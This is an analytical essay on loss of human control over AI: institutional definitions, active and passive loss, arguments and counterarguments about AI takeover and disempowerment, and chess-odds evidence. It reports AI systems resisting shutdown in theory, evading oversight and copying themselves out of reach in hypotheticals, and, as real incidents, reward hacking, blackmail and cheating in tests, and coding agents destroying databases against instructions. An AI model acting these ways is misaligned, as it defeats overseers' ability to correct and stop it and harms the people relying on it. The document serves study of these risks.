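# Loss of human control over outcomes as a mechanism of AI catastrophe

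## What it means to lose control of a system, and of outcomes

Loss of control refers to scenarios in which people can no longer steer advanced AI, or can no longer steer their own future because of it. Many warnings about AI describe a particular disaster, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack on the power grid. A more general claim is that the danger lies in AI systems replacing people in deciding what happens, however that comes about.

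"Control" can mean two things here. Control over a system is the ability to direct, change or stop a particular AI system. Control over outcomes is people's ability to set goals for their lives and societies and reliably achieve them. The distinction matters if people could be able to switch off every machine and still not be deciding what happens.

### Some basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal by itself, using software tools. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug in a program reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and, if the tests fail, tries something else, without anyone approving each step. When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person still decides whether to act on it, but an agent may already have acted on its own bad decision before anyone sees it.

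Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. It can fail even when no one makes an obvious mistake. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives an example. Researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go there because doing so had always earned the reward during training.

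Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. In another experiment from the same report, researchers trained a system to summarise texts, using ratings from people who had little time to check the summaries. The ratings measured whether a summary satisfied a hurried reader, so training made the summaries more convincing but less true. Many contained invented quotations that the raters took for real.

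Instrumental convergence is the thesis that resources, survival and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so agents with many different goals would seek them. The stock example is a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Nobody gave it the goal of staying switched on, but "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead", so it has a reason to make its off switch hard to use. Some mathematical models support the thesis by showing that most of the ways a sufficiently capable goal-directed system could generalise from its training would lead it to undermine human control. Bengio's panel cautions that some of the key models wrongly assume every way of generalising is equally likely, and that they rely on a notion of "goal" that nobody can yet observe directly in a general-purpose AI model. The models therefore give a reason to think the problem extends beyond the coffee example,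 but no estimate of how often real training produces it.

### How institutions define loss of control

Loss of control now appears in Californian law, a bill before the US Senate and European guidance for AI companies, so people have had to define it. Three definitions show how the term is used in policy.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio's panel uses "loss of control" only for scenarios where no one controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition's wording was "no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for emergency response, adopts the newer wording because it restricts the term to catastrophic cases, and bases its classification on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

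The European Union defines loss of control in its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which the European Commission released in July 2025. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose drafting was led by independent experts, describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Developers who sign must treat this as one of four specified systemic risks, alongside mass-casualty weapons, cyber attacks and large-scale manipulation. The Code is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks it may shape what governments elsewhere expect of AI developers.

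The third definition is from the research organisation RAND. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

These definitions differ a lot in how severe an incident must be to count. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, compared the EU wording with the Safety Report's "no clear path" wording and found that they classify present-day incidents differently. Users arguably cannot reliably direct a model that cheats on a test to get a high score, or the coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Both cases would count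 as loss of control under the EU definition but not under the Safety Report's, since people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues propose a scale in place of a single threshold. "Deviation" covers harm below roughly $1.4 billion, a figure they adapt from a US government threshold for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control is very damaging but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

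All three definitions concern losing control of an AI system. The 2025 Safety Report defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour when it acts in unwanted ways. The RAND definition includes catastrophe, but as a result of failed oversight. Under all three, people who can still oversee a system and switch it off have not lost control, even if they are getting little or nothing of what they want. Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment from their study because they judged it too uncertain for their method, which needed a scenario's economic cost.

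### Control as setting goals and achieving them

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom first establish what control is. They define being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and then reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires.

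Each condition excludes some outcomes from human control. Faster-than-light travel is excluded because nobody can attain it. Winning the lottery without cheating is possible, but it is excluded because nobody can do it reliably. The sunrise is excluded because it will happen whatever anyone does. The reliability required depends on the setting. An engineer may want a machine to run 95% of the time, while a traveller wants to arrive unless something extraordinary happens.

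Whoever sets the goals can be a person, a company, a government or a scattered research community, and all of these can contain smaller groups with goals of their own. This makes control relative. To ask whether control has gone, one has to say whose control it was and at what level, because someone can lose control of a small matter and keep it over the large one that the small matter served. (Chin and colleagues also derive four requirements that anyone in control must meet.)

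Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook, which shows most clearly how their view differs from the institutional definitions. People want control over an instrument for the sake of the outcomes it can bring about, but having that control may not produce those outcomes. People can therefore lose control of outcomes without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues point to courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals swamped with fake submissions. A model that writes a fake paper at its user's request is under that user's control, but such papers make it harder for journal editors to find and publish sound research.

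Chin and colleagues define control so broadly that, by their own account, losing it has long been possible and requires nothing like superintelligence. Their definition covers both a swamped journal and the end of human influence over the future, so it cannot by itself pick out a catastrophe. To do that, it must be narrowed to the loss, by humanity or very large groups, of control over things that people cannot do without. This narrower definition comes close to what the philosopher Adam Bales calls disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

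Some writers argue that humanity has no control over its economy or politics to lose, because it never had any. Chin and colleagues discuss a version of this objection from social theory, which holds that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it. They reply that control, as they use the word, mostly means watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions, "imperfectly, but meaningfully", until it tends towards the desired result. Control of this kind seems enough for the general claim about AI, which is that people could come to have less control than before, as a parliament that already steers an economy badly could lose some of its remaining influence.

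### Active and passive loss

The Safety Reports distinguish two kinds of loss of control. One is active loss of control, in which AI systems evade or oppose human direction, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves difficult to shut down. This can happen even if the system's goals did not go wrong in training. The 2025 edition notes that a single motivated person with a sufficiently capable system might hand over control on purpose, by instructing it to resist interference and ignore all later requests.

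Passive loss of control happens when people hand decisions to AI and can no longer follow or reverse them. Sometimes the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to supervise meaningfully. In other cases people could supervise the system, but they trust it and nobody requires them to check. Psychologists have documented many cases of automation bias, a complacent reliance on the recommendations of automated systems. A company or government may also delegate more than it would like to in order to keep up with a rival.

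Researchers have focused mostly on active loss. According to a footnote in the 2026 edition, its chapter on loss of control covers only that kind, and some of the passive scenarios appear under risks to human autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explicitly includes both kinds in its definition. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) found a related disagreement about speed. Some writers expect a quick, overt takeover, while others expect threats and weaknesses to accumulate until some event triggers a loss of control.

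Active and passive loss differ in how people lose control, which is a separate question from whether they lose control of a system or of outcomes. In many passive scenarios, the AI would still stop if someone told it to, but people don't understand enough to know when to tell it, or can't bear the consequences of stopping it. Corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown, is therefore a much more direct remedy for active loss than for passive loss.

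### Four combinations

Since people can keep or lose control over systems, and keep or lose control over outcomes, there are four cases.

| | People keep control over outcomes | People lose control over outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep control over AI systems** | Developers want chatbots to produce less offensive text, train them on human feedback, and largely succeed. | Users tell AI models to write fake evidence and fake papers. The models comply, and courts and journals struggle to do their work. |
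| **People lose control over an AI system** | A coding system wipes a company's database against instructions. People step in, and life outside the company goes on as before. | A system evades oversight, copies itself out of reach and takes over infrastructure that people need to live. (Hypothetical.) |

The database case shows why the level matters, because the company lost something it wanted to keep but society lost nothing it would notice. On a larger scale, the 2025 Safety Report observes that computer viruses have long been able to spread almost irreversibly and in large numbers, yet the internet has not collapsed. So a system can be impossible to recall without causing a catastrophe. One writer whom Barrett and colleagues cite holds that losing control over an AI is in itself a psychological harm, whatever follows. Even if that is right, this harm is much smaller than the one in the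 general claim.

Losing control of outcomes while each system still follows instructions is the harder case to picture on a large scale. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, uses the "flash crash" of 2010 as a precedent. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The crash did not require any algorithm to depart from its owner's instructions, and no one in particular was responsible for the result. People then intervened and reversed the damage, so the loss was brief. Safety engineers know this pattern well, and Barrett and colleagues stress that a larger system could become dangerous even if every AI in it operated exactly as its developers trained it to.

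The same taxonomy contains a fictional story, the "production web", about a lasting loss of control over companies. Companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and soon the software does most of the managing. Fully automated companies work faster and more cheaply and prefer to trade with each other, so firms that insist on human workers fall behind. In time, a group of companies in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing can supply one another without human input. Life improves for most people meanwhile, but auditors find no records they can read, and board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are using up farmland, water and breathable air, the facilities are too secure and too necessary to shut down. In the story's best ending, people do manage a shutdown, and decades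 of economic dislocation follow.

The story isn't evidence of how likely any of this is, but it shows the order in which events could happen. The companies start out obedient, but eventually no one can stop them, so they move from one row of the table to the other. By then, people have already lost control of the outcome through many purchases that each made sense to the buyer. If we defined loss of control only as a system escaping control, we would recognize the problem late.

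### Early warnings

These worries are nearly as old as computing. Alan Turing wrote that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), although, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out, the machines in the novel never do. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good added the threat of machines that rapidly improve themselves. The warning closest to the general claim came from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the assumption that people will always be able to interfere with a machine they have made. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but a fast machine may finish its task long before they do, and then "effective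 control of our machines may be nullified" by the slowness of human action. Draughts programs could already beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener also thought that a means of stopping the machine would not be enough, because people need to know when to use it. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. In one of his examples, which involves no rebellion and hardly any intelligence, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, and a mountain of unsaleable bottles bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

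## The philosophical argument that the danger lies in who decides

Wiener's factory owner made one bad decision and found out too late. A broader argument is that people will stop making important decisions altogether, because AI systems will make better ones. This argument involves no particular machine or disaster, so critics have asked whether it is too general to believe.

### From better decisions to a bad future

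The most compact version is AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024). AI Impacts is a research group that catalogues arguments about existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Its example is driving. Human control of cars may soon be a disadvantage and become rare, and the same could happen wherever people now use their judgement. The argument has five steps:

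1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore give most decisions to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will often also be able to take decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they will be good at manipulating situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people don't control the future, it will be bad by human standards.

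"Better" can mean that AI systems think better, cost less or work faster, so the argument doesn't depend on unfathomable intelligence. A company might hand its purchasing to a system that chooses no more wisely than its buyers did, if the system works all night for almost nothing. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (AI Impacts, 2024) presents speed as a separate argument. People need time to make choices that are better than random, so if events move fast enough, human choice stops making a difference. One reply listed there is that AI could also speed up the ways people take part in decisions.

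The argument covers both passive and active loss of control, and the two can mix. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, whom AI Impacts quotes, imagines highly capable AI personal assistants that give their users biased information and take on more and more responsibility until they effectively control large corporations. The shorter version in *Ten arguments* reaches the same conclusion without mentioning manipulation. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, also argued in 2014, without appealing to manipulation, that people will find it increasingly hard to control events directly once machines do nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines.

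The weakest step in the argument seems to be the one from "AI systems make most decisions" to "people lose control". AI Impacts itself gives the main objection: people already own software far superior to them and don't generally seem to lose power because of it. A navigation app chooses every turn, but the driver still arrives at the address they chose. The number of decisions AI systems make therefore doesn't settle who is in control, because one decision about a goal can matter more than a thousand about how to reach it. For the step to work, AI systems would also have to choose the goals, or choose how to pursue them in a way that people cannot check.

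Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk, uses an analogy to show how the second of these could happen. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult allies. The child needs to hire someone to run it, but interviews, work trials and references don't help much, because a dishonest applicant can do well in all of them. The child therefore makes the most important decision, whom to hire, without a good basis for it.

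AI Impacts answers worries like this by comparing AI systems to companies, which are also more competent than individual people. People protect themselves by keeping track of which companies deserve trust and letting them compete for customers, and they could treat AI systems the same way. This seems right where customers can eventually tell that they bought something bad. It helps the child much less, because the child may find out only when the money has gone.

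The philosopher Leonard Dung reaches a similar conclusion from different premises. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Dung, 2024) argues that AI capable of disempowering humanity is possible by 2100, and that incentives and poor coordination mean someone will build it. Because alignment is hard and many developers may try to build it, Dung argues, some of this AI will be misaligned and will try to disempower humanity, since doing so helps with a wide range of misaligned goals. This argument fails if the AI is obedient. The AI Impacts version could still hold in that case, but only if its defenders can show that people lose control by delegating decisions.

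### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think they can warn of losing control over AI without saying exactly how it would happen. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book treats loss of control over superhuman AI as the "one easy call" in a future whose details nobody can foresee.

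They explain why on the book's website, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, using the chess program Stockfish. You would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but you can easily predict that it will beat you, even though the moves determine the result. This is possible, they say, because the rules fix a vast structure of possible games, and a stronger player knows more about that structure than you do. If Stockfish makes a move that surprises you, you should conclude that you missed something in the position and that your chances are worse than you thought.

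The analogy assumes that the two sides have incompatible goals. The discussion *chess bots do not have goals* includes the objection that a program trained to win in a narrow domain won't therefore try to win in the real world. The reply is that the worry is about a future system that pursues its aims in the real world as relentlessly as Stockfish does on the board, not about Stockfish itself. This answers the objection for active loss of control, provided someone builds such a system. For passive loss, a better comparison is a player who wins by copying Stockfish's moves from a phone, leaving Stockfish to decide every move.

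The analogy also assumes that the game starts level. In chess, a stronger player can give "odds" by starting without some of the pieces. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, used odds to test the claim that an amateur cannot expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal has an Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) of about 1100, compared with about 2200 for a master and 3549 for Stockfish 14. Those ratings imply that titotal would win roughly one in 1.3 million games played without odds. But when Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten, by avoiding big blunders and trading pieces at every opportunity until the extra queen decided the game. When Stockfish started without a rook instead, titotal needed about fifty games to get one win. titotal concluded that some imbalances of resources are too large for any intelligence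 to overcome. A rogue AI that people caught early might face such an imbalance, since it would still rely on them for electricity and hardware.

Newer programs have weakened this evidence. Stockfish picks the moves that are best against perfect replies, which works poorly from a hopeless position against someone who makes mistakes. The volunteers behind the chess program Leela trained versions of it to play at a disadvantage, against networks that imitate human play. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a person now needs to be nearly as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in fast games when Leela starts without its queen.

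Fast games favour the machine, so the slow games in Jerusalem are a better test. The human players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. Leela started without a rook, moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents ranging from good club players to an International Master. Every player who beat it had an accuracy score of at least 97%. The organisers estimated that, at rook odds, the extra thinking time was worth about 600 rating points to the humans.

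The strongest players do lose to Leela Chess Zero at short time limits. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reported that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost a blitz match by 9.5 to 4.5 even though Leela started each game without a rook, and that he had expected the missing rook to make more difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes games in which Leela started without its queen and its opponents without a knight. Each side had three minutes plus one second per move. After more than 400 games against titled players, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, was ahead, by 20 to 14.

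Even so, titotal's general point holds, because some handicaps are still too large for Leela to overcome. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a collection of online results, had played perhaps fifteen normal games of chess ever, but beat Leela on about the tenth attempt when it started without bishops or knights. The compiler also suspects that the figures overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or switch to a harder handicap.

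A large advantage in resources can beat superior intelligence, but it is easy to underestimate how large the advantage must be. In chess, starting without a queen looked like a decisive handicap for a program playing against people, until someone trained a program on the mistakes people make. Nobody knows what advantage in resources would be equivalent to a queen in a conflict with AI. And if people hand over most decisions, as AI Impacts expects, they will reduce their own advantage while the conflict is under way.

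### Does the cleverer side win?

Katja Grace, the main author of the AI Impacts argument about inferiority, also wrote one of the most thorough critiques of this kind of reasoning. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questions the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater power.

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes this to what millions of other people discovered, stored up and organised, and hardly at all to his own intelligence. An AI somewhat cleverer than any single person is therefore unlikely to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann on the staff. Grace concedes that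 AI systems are probably better placed than people to absorb humanity's stored knowledge and to coordinate with each other. Her point is a good reason to doubt that one slightly superhuman system could take over, but a weaker reason to doubt that millions of them could.

She also finds little evidence that cleverness overwhelms other advantages. Elephants are cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa has little influence on world affairs. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty all help people gain power, and AI systems may start with none of these. Comparisons between people would show little if all humans were about equally clever, but Grace argues that the gap between mediocre and excellent human performance is often large, as chess ratings show.

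Some tasks leave little room to do better. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because the weather is chaotic. But Grace makes an exception for competition, where all that matters is being better than the opponent. A struggle over who controls something is a competition, so the exception applies to it.

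The case for delegating a job to an AI agent depends on how much better the agent would do it than a person with the latest AI tools, and that advantage may be small. People also have a reason to do the job themselves or use simpler software, because they don't understand AI systems well enough to predict them. Mistrust could slow delegation even where AI performs better, though probably not where a rival has already gained a lead by taking the risk of delegating.

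Finally, Grace rewrites the whole case for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals that don't match human welfare very well, and they are more capable than any individual, yet few people regard them as a threat to human existence. If that is because corporations consist of people, who can restrain them from inside, then the case for AI risk needs to include that difference. The difference is real, and it becomes more important as AI agents replace employees, because a company without staff has nobody inside who might refuse an order.

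Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that people will keep building more capable systems because they want harder things done, and that competition makes those things harder still. Winning an election, for example, is harder against a party that also has a powerful AI. They argue that people will eventually build something that could disempower humanity, which largely avoids the question of what slightly superhuman AI could do.

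A sceptic can answer that the level of ability needed to seize control will rise as well. One modern soldier with a machine gun could have defeated a small ancient army, but no soldier today can seize a city alone, because everyone else has modern weapons too. Similarly, people could use AI systems to keep other AI systems in check. Whether this works depends partly on whether the AI systems would side with each other. But Jenner and Treutlein think people could lose control without any AI winning a fight. In another of their scenarios, people own the whole economy on paper but find it harder and harder to get the outcomes they want.

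Most of Grace's objections concern contests, and that scenario doesn't involve one. The analogy of gnats and elephants doesn't fit it either, because gnats don't hand their affairs over to elephants. Only the objections about tools and trust still apply, because they concern whether people would hand over so much in the first place.

### Many routes to the same outcome

A claim that covers every way of losing control is at least as probable as a claim about any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five independent routes, each with a 3% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.97⁵, or about 86%, so the chance of at least one is about 14%. A critic could correctly judge each route unlikely and still badly underestimate the total probability.

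But this depends heavily on the routes being independent. If either all five routes happen or none does, the total is 3%. Real cases probably fall in between. Suppose that none of the routes is possible unless AI greatly outstrips people, and that this has a 6% chance. If it happens, each route has an independent 50% chance. Each route still has a 3% chance overall, but the total is only about 5.8%, because it can't exceed the 6% chance of the condition they share.

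The routes by which people might lose control do seem to share conditions like this, since almost all of them are affected by how capable AI becomes and how well developers can align it. AI Impacts warns in a footnote that its ten arguments often don't point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence, and that some describe the same path to the same catastrophe in different terms. The number of arguments therefore doesn't by itself show that catastrophe is likely.

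Each added premise also makes it less likely that all of them are true. The argument about inferiority in *Ten arguments* has four steps. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about 41%. The conclusion could still be true for other reasons, so 41% isn't an upper limit on its probability. But readers can easily agree with each step in turn and end up more confident than this calculation supports.

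The claim that people will lose control by some route is more probable than a claim about any one route, but it is harder to test. A prediction that a particular virus will escape from a particular laboratory by a particular date can turn out wrong, while "people will lose control somehow" comes with no date or list of warning signs. The general claim is also harder to act on. Someone worried about engineered pandemics can ask DNA suppliers to screen their orders, but no similar measure guards against loss of control in general.

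Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this objection against Yudkowsky and Soares. They say that a theory about how training shapes AI should make predictions about earlier, weaker systems, and that a theory that makes none is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an actual hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite behaviour in existing systems, such as blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks, as evidence that AI has alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are distinctly human. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that friendly behaviour proves little, because many goals could produce it. The critics compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office.

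Barnett and colleagues also reject the idea that humanity gets only one try. They expect AI systems to pass through a middle stage in which, like Microsoft, they would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. During that stage, people could notice problems and fix them. A review in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, is more moderate. It calls the book's central thesis unproven because the thesis depends on three open questions, including whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

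A claim that can't be tested in practice may still be true, but people should be suspicious of great confidence in it. The chess analogy is misleading here because our confidence in Stockfish comes from the huge number of games it has won, and AI has no such record against humanity. The argument about delegation is a bit easier to test than the argument about hostile superintelligence, because researchers can already measure whether people hand decisions to AI and whether they can take them back. They can't yet measure whether this amounts to losing control of the future.

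### From AI power to human powerlessness

If AI systems become very powerful, it doesn't automatically follow that people become powerless. Bales examines this step in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek power, get a lot of it and not care about human flourishing, and then asks what would happen to people.

Bales distinguishes power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things. If a researcher gets rich by curing cancer, both the researcher and the cured patients gain power-to. The usual reason to expect AI systems to seek power is instrumental convergence, which concerns their ability to achieve goals and is therefore about power-to. Concluding that people must lose power because AI systems will gain it would confuse the two kinds. A sound argument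 has to explain how gains for AI would lead to losses for people, and Bales describes three kinds of loss.

Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. A good basketball coach has legitimate power over the players, held with their consent and for their benefit, and so doesn't disempower them. On one view, domination requires only that AI systems could control people, even if they never do. Bales thinks his assumptions lead fairly directly to this sort of domination, because the AI systems would run crucial parts of the army and the economy and could ignore human interests.

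AI systems would exercise such power only if they had a reason to control people, such as wanting human labour or wanting to stop people from interfering. They would therefore have to fall within a fairly narrow range of ability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A system below it can't control people, and a system far above it has nothing to gain from their work and nothing to fear from them. Perhaps every AI will pass through this zone as it becomes more capable, or perhaps any system strong enough to rule people would already have no use for them. Even inside the zone, force may not be the best method. War is risky and expensive, which is one reason countries often trade for what they want, and an AI that used force would risk retaliation from people with AI systems of their own.

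Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives, which includes getting food and shelter and forming relationships. An AI with power over people wouldn't have to cause this. It could pay them to work and keep them away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments do now. The danger increases if the AI has what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, which cover huge scales and long periods. A trading system that has to advise on one share within the next minute has no use for all the world's resources, but one that must make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, might try to acquire them all. It could then leave people with too little to live on, without giving them an order. Bales quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the AI doesn't hate you, "but you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Incapacitation of this kind doesn't require the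 Goldilocks zone, because the AI has no goals that concern people.

Disenfranchisement, humanity's loss of influence over civilisation, also depends mostly on broadly scoped goals, because an AI with modest aims has little reason to care where civilisation is going. A single human dictator ruling the world would not count as disenfranchisement, since a human would still be deciding. People could be disenfranchised and still live well. In Bales's example, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation in which people have no say.

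The most radical outcomes therefore require several things to go wrong together. Some AI systems would have to pursue, on a vast scale, goals that people had failed to make compatible with human flourishing. These systems would also have to be much more capable than people and probably more numerous, and people would first have to hand them a good deal of power. On the routes that involve ruling people, the Goldilocks zone must exist and force must work better than trade. Bales doesn't say that every one of these claims must be true. He thinks the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if the assumptions of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom hold, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and says the matter is unsettled.

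Bales's conclusion applies to takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. He deliberately leaves aside the possibility that AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and shape. He also mentions, without pursuing it, that many systems with modest goals might together do what no single one intended, as a plague of locusts can strip a field. In the AI Impacts argument, people give their influence away, so they might be disenfranchised without any AI having vast ambitions. A slow version of this, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, needs different evidence from the kind Bales asks for.

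### Did humanity ever control its future?

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, doubts that "losing control of our future" clearly describes the danger. He argues that no generation gets to choose what comes next as long as competition is strong or societies drift at random. Ten thousand years ago, nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering. Nor did anyone choose the rise of large states, the spread of slavery and infectious disease, or the hardening of social hierarchies. The move to the modern industrial world was not a choice either, and the people who lived through it barely understood it.

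Chin and colleagues' point that control can be imperfect only partly answers this, because it's far from clear that anyone had even imperfect control over the transition to farming.

Garfinkel suggests three sharper versions of the worry. The first is that even the most powerful individuals will have unusually little influence over their own lives and surroundings. He illustrates this with the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have at least as much control over the distant future as hunter-gatherers had, but they have far less control over their own lives. In Bales's terms, this is close to incapacitation. The second version is that future people will be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in. The third is that humanity may soon have, and could miss, a rare chance to take control of its future by coordinating well and making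 some decisions permanent.

None of these necessarily involves misaligned AI. People could miss the chance to coordinate even if every AI did roughly what its users intended. Garfinkel compares this with the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear weapons. The plan failed mainly because of politics, and better engineering wouldn't have saved it.

Some who disagree with Garfinkel reply that humanity stands to lose the potential for control. Someone who has never voted still loses something when a government abolishes elections. A stronger form of the reply is that AI will take control of the future one way or another, so shaping this transition is humanity's only chance to decide anything about the long run. This form is less likely to be true because it claims more, but it would matter more if it were true.

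The modest reply seems good enough to save the argument. The argument's defenders no longer need to claim that people are in charge now, but they do need to claim that people would otherwise have gained more control, perhaps through better institutions or forecasting. The historical evidence for this is limited. Garfinkel also separates whether the future will be worse from whether people will have less freedom to choose it, two questions that the phrase "losing control" conflates. He thinks the AI transition could turn out much worse by our values than farming did by the values of hunter-gatherers, even if we have just as little say in it as they did.

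### Is losing control bad in itself?

AI Impacts treats control mainly as a means, since the last step of its argument is that a future without human control will be bad by human values. This requires AI systems to choose badly, which Grace also questions. People disagree about what is good, so human values cover a range, and an AI whose values fell within that range might shape the future no worse than a stranger would. Human control doesn't guarantee a good future either. Another of the ten arguments that AI Impacts lists is that people who agree about most things today might, with much more power, choose futures that others would consider catastrophic.

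Other philosophers think that domination is bad even under a kind master. This idea comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, especially Philip Pettit. He holds that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. Robert Sparrow applies the idea to AI and argues that even a friendly superintelligence would be our master. On this view, the comfortable humans in Bales's galaxy have lost something important even if every decision the AI makes is wise.

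Bales mostly leaves the question open, but some of his remarks help answer it. It matters who loses control, because a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it. The answer also depends on when one asks. If AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be fair for them to have most of the say once they existed, but people today could still reasonably decide not to create that situation.

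Someone who cares only about results also has reasons to want people in charge. People who want humanity to survive currently make many decisions, and Bales counts this as a safeguard that disenfranchisement would remove. Keeping control may also be an easier mistake to correct than giving it up. People can hand control over later if AI systems prove to choose well, but they may be unable to take it back if the systems choose badly. People could do considerable harm in the meantime, and how much harm one expects will depend on how much one trusts those in charge.

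## Systems analysis: what would put AI beyond human ability to respond

If people hand control to AI systems that then choose badly, taking it back is partly a practical task. People have to notice the problem, find its cause, agree on a response and carry it out before the damage becomes permanent. They manage this with most machines, so anyone who claims that AI could make it impossible should be able to say which step would fail.

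Chin and colleagues draw on cybernetics, engineering and management theory to list four requirements for human control. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening that keeps a process on course. They need requisite variety, which means enough different responses to deal with the disturbances that can arise. Finally, the people and machines they rely on must have sub-goals that fit their overall goals. A heated office meets all four requirements if someone can set the temperature, the thermostat reads the room and switches the boiler on and off, the boiler can keep the office warm in a blizzard, and nobody is running the air conditioning at the same time.

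When one of the four fails, people lose some control, but perhaps only at one level. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but it sank because the iceberg opened five. Even then, the passengers would probably have survived with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation.

### Setting goals and changing them

People who cannot meet or communicate cannot set common goals. A fault in AI software that stopped a country's trains or internet service could keep a parliament from sitting, even if no AI system took its place. Smaller failures of this kind have happened. In December 2025 Kiro, an AI coding agent, deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. People who relied on the service lost some control over their work, even though the agent did not take control of Amazon.

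Changing an AI system's goals can be harder than setting them, even if the system follows its original instructions perfectly. An organisation may pay a great deal for a system that pursues one set of goals well, then find that it can't afford to replace the system when the organisation's goals change. Or the software may run where nobody can switch it off, for example on a blockchain.

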